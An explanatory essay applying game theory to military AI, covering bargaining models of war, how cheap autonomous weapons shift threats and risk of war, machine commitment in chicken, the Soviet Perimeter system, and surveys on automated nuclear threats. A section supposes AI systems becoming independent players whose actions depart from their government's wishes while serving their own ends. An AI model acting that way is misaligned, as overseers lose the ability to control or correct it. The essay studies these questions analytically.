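# Military AI Systems as Players in Strategic Games Among States

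## When a military AI system counts as a player

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Scholars of war have used it since the mid-twentieth century to ask why states arm, threaten, attack or hold back. The players in their models are nearly always states, and weapons only change the numbers in the model. A better missile, for example, raises a state's chance of winning or reduces its losses from fighting, but the state's leaders make the decisions.

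Military artificial intelligence (AI) complicates that arrangement somewhat. Armed forces use AI software to sort intelligence, rank targets and steer drones, and some automated defences act faster than a person can follow. If software picks the next move in a crisis, a model that lists only two governments may leave out a decision-maker. But much military software, including some that is very sophisticated, makes no choices of the kind game theory deals with. Telling the cases apart requires a few definitions.

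### One game of attack or restraint

Suppose two states, A and B, are in a crisis with each other, and each must choose between attack and restraint. A and B are the players. A player is a decision-maker whose choices respond to what others do or to what it expects them to do. A payoff is a number that ranks how good an outcome is for a player, here from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Information is what each player knows when it chooses. In this simple version, both know all the payoffs, but neither knows the other's move.

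Each state has two actions, so there are four possible outcomes, which the states may rank in different ways. The table gives A's payoffs under three named rankings. B's payoffs are symmetric.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks, B restrains | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Both attack | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A restrains, B attacks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
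| Equilibria without chance moves | Both attack | Both restrain; both attack | One attacks and the other restrains (either way round) |

A strategy is a complete plan of action. In a game where each player moves only once, a strategy is just that move. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

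In the prisoner's dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 2 by attacking and 1 by holding back. Attacking is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both attack and each gets 2. Each would get 3 if both held back, but that is not an equilibrium, because either state could get 4 by attacking instead.

The stag hunt swaps the two top ranks, so a state prefers peace to a successful surprise attack. (The name comes from a story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.) Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, since a state that expects an attack does better to attack as well. If A thinks B will attack with probability q, restraint is worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, and attack is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q, or 3 − q. Restraint is therefore better as long as q is below one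 half. Other payoffs in the same order would move this threshold, so a ranking alone identifies the game but does not determine how likely an attack must seem before attacking becomes the better choice.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Between states, mutual attack is the worst outcome for both. In equilibrium, one state attacks and the other gives way, and each prefers to be the attacker. There is also an equilibrium in which each state chooses at random. With these payoffs, each attacks with probability one half, so both attack one time in four. A state that could show it was unable to give way would win, which is part of the appeal of having a machine carry out a threat.

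Writers on war use "stability" in several senses. One is crisis stability, which means that no side gains by striking first. The stag hunt is stable in this sense while each side expects restraint, but not once q exceeds one half. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" might push even rational states past that threshold, as each side's fear increases the other's. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1989 that no such spiral arises between rational adversaries. Fearon (1995) presents both views in a footnote to *Rationalist explanations for war*.

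An equilibrium is dynamically stable if a small disturbance dies out instead of growing. Suppose a radar fault raises each side's estimate of an attack in the stag hunt from 0.1 to 0.3. Restraint is still the better choice for both, so each sees the other hold back and their estimates fall again. A fault that raised both estimates to 0.6 would start a war. An analyst who knows only that mutual restraint is an equilibrium cannot tell how large a disturbance it can withstand.

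An agreement is coalition-stable if no group of players can do better by breaking away from it, a property that starts to matter with three or more players. If three states split a prize equally and a state that leaves alone gets nothing, the split is an equilibrium. But it is not coalition-stable if any two states can leave together, seize the prize and take half each.

### Why states fight when a bargain would cost less

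The attack-or-restraint game leaves out bargaining, which governments do all the time. War is harder to explain once states can bargain. Fighting destroys things, so some division of whatever is in dispute should leave both sides better off than a war over it. Fearon modeled this puzzle and asked what could stop rational states from finding such a division.

Say the two states dispute a prize worth 1, perhaps a strip of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. On average A gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both states prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

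Those divisions are the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width, 0.2, is the sum of the two sides' costs. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. If p rises to 0.9, the range moves up to between 0.8 and 1, with the same width. In this model, a lopsided balance of power changes who gets what but does not by itself make war rational.

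The order of moves determines where in the range the states settle. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works through a version in which B makes one offer and A accepts it, turns it down or fights. If B knows the odds and the costs, it offers the least A will take, which is 0.5 with the numbers above. A does no better than it would at war. B keeps 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it would have had after a war, so B gets everything the two save by not fighting. This holds however large the concession, so with full information B always prefers to buy A off.

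Fearon names two main reasons why rational states may fight all the same. The first is private information, together with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose B does not know how strong A is. B thinks there is a three-in-four chance that A would win with probability 0.6, as before, and a one-in-four chance that A would win with probability 0.8. A strong A will accept nothing below 0.7. B can offer 0.7 and be sure of peace, keeping 0.3. Or it can offer 0.5. Then a weaker A accepts and B keeps 0.5, while a strong A fights and B gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The average is 0.4, which is better than 0.3, so B gambles and accepts a one-in-four risk of war. A strong A could of course announce its strength. But a weak A would make the same announcement to get the bigger share, and B has no reason to believe either. (Hidden war costs cause trouble of the same kind, and cheaper ways of fighting affect them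 too.)

His other explanation is the commitment problem. A commitment is an act that removes or penalises one's own later options so that others believe a threat or promise. States have no court above them to enforce their promises, and sometimes one state will have a strong reason to break the bargain that both would like. Suppose states A and B are dividing an income of 1 a year for twenty years. A war now would settle the division permanently and leave B with 0.3 a year after costs, or 6 in total. But A is growing stronger, and from next year it would win a war with probability 0.9. From then on A will take at least 0.8 a year, leaving B with at most 0.2. Even if A gives B the whole income this year, peace is worth at most 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 to B, so B does better to attack at once. Both states would prefer peace if A took only 0.6 a year for the full twenty years, but nothing would hold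 A to that promise from next year.

Powell argues that this mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, explains more wars than it might seem to: preventive wars against a rising rival, pre-emptive attacks where striking first brings an advantage, and disputes over things that confer power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. He also uses it to explain wars over a prize that nobody can divide, which Fearon had treated as a separate, third explanation. Powell shows that even when the prize cannot be divided, some agreement exists that both sides prefer to fighting, but they have no way to bind themselves to it.

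He doubts that private information explains as much about war as formal work had assumed. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting each side has usually learned what the other can do. His second example is Britain in 1939, which moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. In the standard model, better information should have brought Britain and Germany closer to a deal.

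In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) raises a different objection, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Many states with secrets and incentives to bluff never fight, and Gartzke argues that whether a given pair does is nearly random. So the bargaining model helps explain what makes war possible but is poor at predicting when it will happen. The same limit applies when an AI system is added to the model.

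### Tool, delegate or independent player

The analysis so far treats a state as a single decision-maker. Fearon acknowledges this simplification in his first footnote, where he says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject, and he sets aside leaders who benefit from a war while their population suffers for it. A military AI system works inside that single decision-maker, alongside analysts, lawyers and officers, and the question is when to count it as a separate player.

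Two questions help. Does the system's choice change when the strategies of others change? And whose preferences predict what it will choose?

Most military AI is a tool rather than a player, because people still make the choices. It changes the payoffs or the odds of the state that uses it. If image-recognition software raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, the bargaining range moves to between 0.6 and 0.8, and an analyst can capture the whole effect by changing that one probability. Tools can still matter enormously. For example, a weapon that made a surprise attack more attractive than peace would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma without adding a player.

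Even an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human authorisation once activated, can be a tool in this sense. For example, a drone that hunts for radar transmitters finds its own targets, but whoever launched it made the strategic choice. The drone will attack the same transmitter whether the enemy government means to surrender or to retaliate.

A delegate system is an AI system that makes moves on behalf of a state, such as a program with authority to answer cyberattacks that chooses its reply according to who is attacking and what they are likely to do next. Its choices respond to the other side and can be predicted from the preferences of the state that installed it. A model could treat the government and the program as one player if the government could list in advance what the program would do in every situation, because the program would then be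 carrying out a strategy the government had already chosen. In practice, nobody can write that list for a complex system. The delegate also acts within seconds and on different information from the cabinet's. Even with identical payoffs, a minister and a program may choose differently in the same crisis, in which case the model has to specify which of them is moving.

An independent AI player also responds to others, but it pursues payoffs distinct from those of any state. Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and two former technology executives described something like this in a November 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024). The essay contrasts two worlds. In one, humans remain the main actors, with AI informing and advising them, and countries keep a degree of stability based on shared norms. In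 the other, AI emerges as "a practically independent political, diplomatic, and military set of entities", and the old balance of power gives way to an uncharted "disequilibrium".

That is a conditional conjecture, and the word "disequilibrium" needs some care. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided players may choose their moves at random. Adding AI players cannot eliminate equilibrium in that sense. It could well produce more equilibria, equilibria that are worse for people, or equilibria that nobody can work out in time, and any of these could cause a balance of power to break down.

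The question about preferences is harder to answer than the one about response. Most of the time, a state and its AI system would make the same choices whether the system was pursuing the state's interests or its own. Only situations in which those interests diverge can show which it is pursuing, and in military affairs such situations are rare and dangerous to stage. Even then, a system that acts against its government's wishes may have made a mistake, as when a defence program misreads a flock of birds and fires. The evidence for an independent player would be departures from the government's wishes that keep serving the same end, and serve it better as the system becomes more capable.

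A company's preferences might also predict a system's choices. In late 2025 and early 2026, the AI developer Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the Council on Foreign Relations in *The AI Balance of Power*, the Pentagon designated the firm a supply-chain risk even while Claude, Anthropic's language model, was supporting US operations in Iran. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain orders, a general who wants to predict its behavior has to know the developer's preferences as well as the government's. The model would then be a delegate with two principals, who would want different things in some crises.

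### Where present systems stand

As far as outsiders can tell, AI for targeting is at the tool end of the scale. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, merges satellite images, drone feeds, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. Claude, embedded in Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. One was a girls' school in Minab, where 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander for the region, said in a March video that "Humans will always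 make final decisions on what to shoot", as TRT World reported in *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. Former officials told Albergotti that people had drawn up the target list and missed the school, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Bloomberg later reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. By that account, which The New Indian Express relays in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the site passed review by imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, who were all confident in a record that still marked it as a military base. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by 26 November the Pentagon had still not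 released its findings. The public record therefore indicates that people approved the strike, but not how much they relied on Maven's advice. They may have relied on it heavily, since officers had only days to approve more than 1,000 targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that such short reviews make meaningful human control increasingly difficult. Even so, hurried reviews would not make Maven a player. Nothing public suggests that it took into account how Iran would respond, and Feldstein complains that these systems generate targets without addressing whether more strikes bring victory.

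The literature on AI and the decision to go to war is mostly about the future. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, expects AI to change how leaders prepare for war and decide on it. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, go further and call more direct contributions by existing AI systems to such decisions "imminent and inevitable". They see two routes. In automated self-defence, a machine's response to a cyberattack, or an encounter between uncrewed submarines or aircraft, could start a conflict before any government has chosen one, and the machine would be a delegate. In decision support, software predicts or recommends but people make the final decision, so the software would be a tool. They argue that courts, hospitals and airlines already rely on such systems, that governments going to war need the forecasts these systems offer, and that no state wants to fall behind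 a rival. This is a reasonable case that more direct contributions are likely, but it does not show that they are inevitable, because the uses cited so far are indirect, namely intelligence analysis and trials of software that predicts an adversary's attacks. Their stronger argument concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to what a computer says. They fear that leaders will mistake fluent output for considered judgement and cede the decision to it. If a cabinet accepted all the advice of a system that forecasts an enemy's replies, that system would in effect be a delegate, even if a person signed each order.

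## How cheaper fighting changes the incentives of states

When autonomous weapons are only tools, the players are still two governments, and the main change is that a government loses less by fighting. Drones cost money to develop, but nobody dies when the enemy shoots one down. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) cites 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 in which no pilot died. Pilots flew those aircraft remotely, so the figure reflects the benefit of taking people off the battlefield rather than the benefit of autonomy. Autonomy should add to the savings, since the machines also need fewer operators.

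In the bargaining model, whether cheaper fighting makes war more likely depends on whose costs fall and on how much each side knows about the other's costs.

### Demands against an opponent with hidden costs

States A and B again dispute a prize worth 1. This time A proposes the share it wants, and B can accept or fight but cannot make a counter-offer. Miller (2021), in a primer for students, compares this set-up to Austria's ultimatum to Serbia in July 1914, when Serbia hedged on one point and Austria went to war.

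Both states know A's probability of winning, p, and A's loss from fighting, c<sub>A</sub>. Only B knows its own loss, c<sub>B</sub>, which to A is equally likely to be any value between 0 and C. A cannot learn c<sub>B</sub> by asking, because B would gain by naming a low figure.

Solving such a game starts with the last decision, which is B's. War would give B 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> on average. Suppose A demands p + d, which is its expected share of the prize plus an extra d. Accepting leaves B with 1 − p − d, so B fights if its cost is below d. Since every cost between 0 and C is equally likely, the chance of war is d/C.

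A can work this out too. It gets p + d if B accepts and p − c<sub>A</sub> on average if B fights, so its expected payoff is

(1 − d/C)(p + d) + (d/C)(p − c<sub>A</sub>) = p + d − d(d + c<sub>A</sub>)/C.

A slightly larger d brings A more when B accepts but makes a refusal more likely. The two effects balance where 1 = (2d + c<sub>A</sub>)/C, which gives d = (C − c<sub>A</sub>)/2. A therefore demands p + (C − c<sub>A</sub>)/2, and war follows with probability

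(1 − c<sub>A</sub>/C)/2.

Powell calls this kind of choice a risk-return trade-off and observes that the best solution usually carries some risk of war. Fearon states more generally that, under broad conditions, a state that cannot learn its rival's costs will run some risk of war as long as its own costs are not too large, which here means that c<sub>A</sub> is below C. The two states agree about p throughout, so they can go to war without disagreeing about who is stronger. Fearon used that point against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had traced most wars to such disagreements.

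The table shows what happens when fighting becomes five times cheaper for one side or for both, with p = 0.6.

| Case | C | A's cost | A's demand | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new weapons | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 25% |
| Only A's fighting gets cheaper | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 45% |
| Both sides' fighting gets cheaper | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 25% |
| Only B's fighting gets cheaper | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0% |

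When fighting gets cheaper only for A, a refusal hurts A less, so it asks for more and B refuses more often. The expected loss from fighting (the chance of war times the cost) also shifts toward B, falling from 0.025 to 0.009 for A and rising from about 0.006 to 0.020 for B. When fighting gets cheaper only for B, the risk of war vanishes, because A still has 0.10 to lose and could gain at most 0.04 by asking for more. In this model, then, cheap drones prevent war if only the state receiving demands has them, but make war more likely if only the state making demands does.

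If both sides' costs fall in proportion, the risk stays at 25%, because the formula contains only the ratio of c<sub>A</sub> to C. This result depends on A also becoming better informed about B. Shrinking C from 0.20 to 0.04 lowers B's likely cost of fighting, but it also shrinks the range of possible costs to a fifth of its width. New weapons may lower costs without narrowing that range. If B's cost lies between 0.05 and 0.25 and A's is 0.10, the same reasoning gives a risk of 12.5%. If each side then saves 0.05, B's cost lies between 0 and 0.20 and A's is 0.05. A is as uncertain about B as before, but the risk has tripled to 37.5%. Weapons with little combat record seem more likely to maintain or increase uncertainty about a rival's costs than to reduce it.

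Cheaper fighting can also matter in a crisis that leaves no time to bargain. CLAWS (2026), a study from an Indian think tank on land warfare, uses the prisoner's dilemma, backward induction and its own scenario exercise to argue that autonomous weapons lower the threshold at which states take risks. The prisoner's dilemma suits that claim poorly, because attack is already the better choice there whatever the weapons cost. The effect is easier to see in the stag hunt, where restraint was better as long as each side put the chance q of an attack by the other below one half. If cheaper weapons add 0.5 to the payoff from attacking, whatever the other side does, restraint is worth 4 − 3q and attack is worth 3.5 − q, so the threshold drops to one quarter. A scare that raises q on both sides to between one quarter and one half would now start a war, whereas before both states would have held back.

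### Threats that cost little to carry out

In the demand game, A does not know how much B would suffer in a fight. When A makes a threat, the uncertain side is B, which does not know whether A would carry it out. A's words alone prove little, because a bluffer would say the same thing.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to make a threat believable. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by arranging to suffer later if the threat turns out to be empty. A public ultimatum ties hands if voters punish leaders who back down. In the equilibria of Fearon's games, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

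Slantchev argues that real military moves tend both to sink costs and to make it harder to back down, and that scholars who looked only at the sunk cost dismissed mobilisation too quickly. An example is a tripwire force, a small garrison near a hostile border that is too weak to stop an invasion. Keeping it there costs money whatever happens, and its destruction would make it very hard for the government at home to stay out of the war.

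In Sterbenz and Trager's analysis of autonomous weapons, a challenger is willing to fight if pv is greater than its cost of war, where p is its probability of winning and v is the value it places on the prize. Suppose v can be at most 1, and the challenger would win with probability 0.8 and lose 0.4 by fighting. It will fight only if v is above 0.5. A challenger with a v of 0.49 would be bluffing if it threatened war, but it would accept a loss of almost 0.49 to send a signal that made the other side give in. A sunk-cost signal must therefore impose a loss of about 0.5 on the sender to deter every bluffer.

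If autonomous weapons cut the cost of war to 0.04, the challenger will fight for anything it values above 0.05, and a signal costing 0.05 is enough to deter the few remaining bluffers. Moving some drones to the border might be a sufficient signal. Sterbenz and Trager call a relationship asymmetric when a strong state faces a target that cannot do it much harm. Their main claim about these relationships is that autonomous weapons make the strong state's threats credible, because everyone can see how little it would lose by carrying them out.

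They expect the same savings to put other signals out of use, because strong states will come to regard tripwires and large troop mobilisations as far too expensive for the size of the dispute. In game theory, a leader could also signal by burning money, but none ever has. Quiet diplomacy also gets harder. A private demand is persuasive when it exposes the sender to some danger, such as the other side arming, finding allies or striking first. A state with overwhelming power runs hardly any such risk, so its private demands carry less information. The political scientist Todd Sechser called this problem "Goliath's curse".

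Reputation also ties a state's hands, because a state that has always carried out its threats would damage its reputation by abandoning one. Sterbenz and Trager worry that this gives both sides a reason to fight. A weak state that would have conceded may hold out to avoid looking like an easy target next time, and a strong state that misjudged its opponent may feel unable to settle for less than it demanded. Reputations also help states learn what others will fight for, which prevents some wars, but Sterbenz and Trager expect the net effect to be more conflict.

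This part of their argument is less secure than the part about credibility, because it is informal and is in tension with their own starting point. If war is so cheap that a target believes nearly any threat, the strong state has little need to stake its reputation. The danger seems greatest when war has become cheap enough for leaders to balk at sending troops as a signal but is still costly enough for the target to doubt their threats.

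Sterbenz and Trager also predict more disputes over small things. In the example above, a challenger that valued the prize at 0.3 would not have fought before the cost of war fell, but it is willing to fight at a cost of 0.04. Sterbenz and Trager suggest that American drone operations in Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere may partly reflect lower costs. The usual explanation is the War on Terror, and they leave it to later research to separate the two explanations.

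More credible threats only partly offset the larger demands that cheap fighting encourages, because they remove a different uncertainty. An arsenal of cheap weapons helps convince B that A will fight, but the 45% risk came from A's uncertainty about how much B is willing to suffer, which the arsenal does not reduce.

Sterbenz and Trager expect little to change between equally matched states. Most of what a state loses in a war is damage that its opponent inflicts, and the state's own drones do not stop missiles from hitting its cities. If the cost of war stays at 0.4, a convincing signal still has to cost about 0.5. A drone deployment that costs 0.05 is not convincing, because a bluffer with a v of 0.3 would make it too. In the extreme case of two nuclear powers, both will still need tripwires and other signals that put people at risk. As machines take over more of the fighting, a government's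 willingness to expose its own soldiers should become stronger evidence of its resolve.

### Contests over a third country

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* is a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026. It uses a formal model of two major powers in confrontation over a third country to study autonomous weapons, and concludes that they may make war more likely by improving a state's prospects of success, lowering the economic cost of war and raising the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, but each would give competitors of the United States slightly more reason to use force against a third country.

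The demand game helps show how much each mechanism depends on its setting. In the case already worked out, lower economic costs raise the risk from 25% to 45%. Political benefits act like a further cut in cost. A leader who loses 0.10 by fighting but gains 0.05 in standing at home has a net cost of 0.05, which puts the risk at 37.5%. If the gain were larger than the loss, the risk would pass 50%.

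Better prospects of success have a different effect. Here too, as when both sides' costs are known, a change in p alters the terms of the deal but not the risk of war. Better odds can cause a war only if something stops the bargain from adjusting, such as secrecy or a very rapid shift in power, or if the challenger must either seize the third country or leave it alone, with no negotiated share in between. The latter is quite plausible when the prize is somebody else's territory.

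The dissertation also examined Russian public opinion and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on support for military intervention in its scenario. Moral arguments could influence support the most. This is evidence against one common version of the political mechanism, in which the public becomes more willing to go to war when it need not fear casualties. However, the result comes from a single scenario in a single country, and a non-significant result does not rule out a small effect. Surveys about the weapons themselves measure something different, since people can approve of a weapon without wanting the war, or the reverse. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected support in similar ways across the four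 countries, and Chinese respondents were the most favourable overall.

RAND recommends that the United States favour technology that improves its odds of winning and lowers the cost of mobilising over technology that makes the fighting itself cheaper. This is meant to deter aggression by making American commitments more credible. Suppose that successfully defending a third country is worth 1 to a defender, which has a 0.6 probability of winning and would lose 0.3 by fighting. If getting its forces there costs another 0.4, its expected payoff is −0.1, and an aggressor can expect no response. Cutting the cost of mobilising to 0.1 raises the payoff to 0.2, so the defender will respond. In this simple example, reducing the cost of fighting by the same amount would work just as well. A possible reason to favour cheaper mobilisation is that a defender bears that cost even if the aggressor then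 backs off, whereas it bears the cost of fighting only if deterrence fails. A high mobilisation cost could therefore discourage a response that might have prevented the war.

This advice seems to conflict with Sterbenz and Trager's argument that a cheap mobilisation between equals is a poor signal. Both can be right, depending on why the aggressor doubts the defender. If it thinks the defender will find it too expensive to send forces, cheaper transport or robots stationed nearby will change its mind. If it thinks the defender is unwilling to fight, neither will help, and between nuclear-armed powers that second doubt is probably the larger one. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an earlier RAND report (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), similarly concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. An ally may therefore feel less protected when machines replace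 the soldiers garrisoned there, even if the machines fight better.

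## Handing a threat to a machine

To make its threats convincing, a government can spend money, stake its reputation, or give up the power to back down. Giving an AI system irrevocable orders to carry out a threat would be an extreme case of tying hands. Whether this would help the government depends mostly on what its rival knows, as a game of chicken shows.

This time the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. If states A and B both yield, each gets 0. If only one yields, it gets −1 and the other gets +1. If both hold firm, they crash and each gets −10.

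Suppose B holds firm with probability h. A then gets −h on average by yielding and (1 − h) − 10h, or 1 − 11h, by holding firm. These are equal when h is 0.1. So in the equilibrium where both states choose at random, each holds firm 10% of the time, they crash 1% of the time, and each gets −0.1 on average.

### How giving up control can win

Suppose A installs a machine that will hold firm whatever happens, and B sees it before choosing. B can get −1 by yielding or −10 by holding firm, so it yields. A gets +1 and nobody crashes. A has gained by removing one of its own options, which would make no sense if nobody else were involved.

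Schelling illustrated this kind of commitment with a driver who wins at chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne applies the example to military AI and stresses that the tactic works only if the other driver knows the wheel is gone.

If B does not know about the machine, it still holds firm 10% of the time, and each time it does, the two now crash. The risk of a crash therefore rises from 1% to 10%. In this game, a secret commitment leaves A's average payoff unchanged at −0.1 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10) and lowers B's from −0.1 to −1.9.

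Schelling also described a weaker threat that "leaves something to chance". If leader A has full control, a threat to crash is hard to believe, because A would rather take −1 than −10 once B has clearly decided to hold firm. Schelling imagined two climbers roped together on a cliff. Neither would jump, but one can frighten the other by moving close enough to the edge to risk a slip.

The payoffs in the game determine how large the risk must be for the threat to work. Suppose B has to decide first and knows that if it holds firm, A's car will crash into it with probability r and otherwise swerve at the last moment. B gets −1 by yielding and 1 − 11r on average by holding firm, so it yields once r exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. A 20% risk is therefore enough, and if B holds firm anyway, A loses 2.8 on average instead of the 10 it would lose if a crash were certain. An AI system that its owner cannot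 fully predict might create such a risk without anyone planning it. Payne thinks this should make both sides cautious before they switch such systems on, but that once two of them face each other, it is unclear at what point either would back down.

### The Soviet dead hand

The best-known historical case is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War to retaliate if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes it largely from interviews with former Soviet officers, whose accounts differ.

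Someone had to activate the system during a crisis. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system checked its communications with the military General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, it transferred authority to launch to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers could send up rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos. The system was only semi-automatic because people still made the final decision, but it bypassed the normal layers of command. Some former officials say the Soviet Union never put it into service, while several others say it was active.

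If the Soviet Union did deploy Perimeter, it did not tell the United States. According to the former officers, the system's purpose was to influence Soviet leaders, so it made no difference whether Washington knew. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning, and who fears that a real strike would destroy the country's ability to respond, has a strong reason to launch at once. Perimeter let that leader wait, because retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and the leader died. It is therefore a good example of automation that might reduce the pressure to strike early. It fits poorly with the discarded steering wheel in the game of chicken, which works only if the other driver sees it.

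### When both sides try to commit

Now suppose B has a machine too, and both states try to lock themselves in at the same moment. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, then 25% of the time both are locked in and they crash. Schelling compared this situation to two people haggling by post, each of whom signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives.

The choice of whether to try to build the machine is itself a game of chicken. Assume that if both attempts fail, both states yield and get 0. If B tries, A's average payoff is −2.5 if it also tries and −0.5 if it does not. If B does not try, A's average payoff is +0.5 if it tries and 0 if it does not. So each state wants to be the only one that tries.

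In *Causes of War*, a survey of formal theories of conflict, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) reach a bleaker result with a model in which the committed side also decides how much to demand. Two states share a territory, and each can challenge the division by demanding more and trying to make its own retreat impossible. An attempt succeeds with probability q. Success means that the challenger would suffer an intolerable loss of face by backing down and that the other side realises this. If both states succeed, there is war, and if only one succeeds, the other can concede or fight.

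Suppose each state holds half of a territory worth 1, each would win a war with probability 0.5, and war would reduce each state's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 to each, so a committed state can demand up to 0.6 before its rival prefers to fight. Let q, the chance that an attempt to commit succeeds, again be one half. If neither state tries to commit, each gets 0.5. If both try, each gets 0.475 on average. If only one tries, it gets 0.55 on average and its rival gets 0.45. Each state therefore does better by trying, whatever the other does, as long as the attempt itself reduces its payoff by less than 0.025. Both try, and they go to war 25% of the time, although both would have been better off if neither had tried.

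This situation differs from the chicken game because a state can choose how much to demand. A state that succeeds in committing will demand so much that its rival does no better by conceding than by going to war. The rival therefore loses nothing by also trying to commit, and it gains whenever its attempt is the only one that works. In chicken the demand is fixed, so giving way remains far better than crashing.

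The probability of war in this model is q², so more reliable commitments make war more likely as long as both sides still try. If q rose to 0.9, both states would be locked in 81% of the time, although both would keep trying only if attempts were almost free. Baliga and Sjöström give a historical parallel from the 1750s, when Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts to claim the Ohio River Valley. Neither government wanted a war, but local commanders clashed in unforeseen ways and neither side could back down.

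The prospect of a more destructive war can encourage such moves. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) presents a related model in which commitments always hold, but each state keeps private what it would lose by making a challenge (foreign sanctions, for example, less any gain in popularity at home). Between evenly matched states, increasing the damage from war at first makes conflict more likely. If the damage were 0.2 in the example above, a committed state could demand 0.7 instead of 0.6, so more states would find a challenge worthwhile. Once war is so destructive that the rival would concede everything, demands cannot grow further, and more damage only deters challenges. Baliga and Sjöström suggest this logic may explain why the Cold War produced so many provocations.

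### How British voters and politicians reacted to an automated threat

No state has openly used an automated nuclear system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, used survey experiments rather than historical cases. They preregistered eleven hypotheses. Five compared explicit nuclear threats with vague ones, and six compared automated threats with threats under human control. The journal version, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), focuses on the six about automation.

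Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. In the automated version, respondents also read that the system is switched on.

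Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In the first survey of the public, about 400 people read each version. The second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. This made the test harder. The third survey used the same softer wording with Members of Parliament. Only 117 took part, so each read both versions, in random order.

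| Automated threat compared with a human-controlled one | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, October 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not a significant difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Not significantly higher | Higher: support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points |
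| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not a significant difference |

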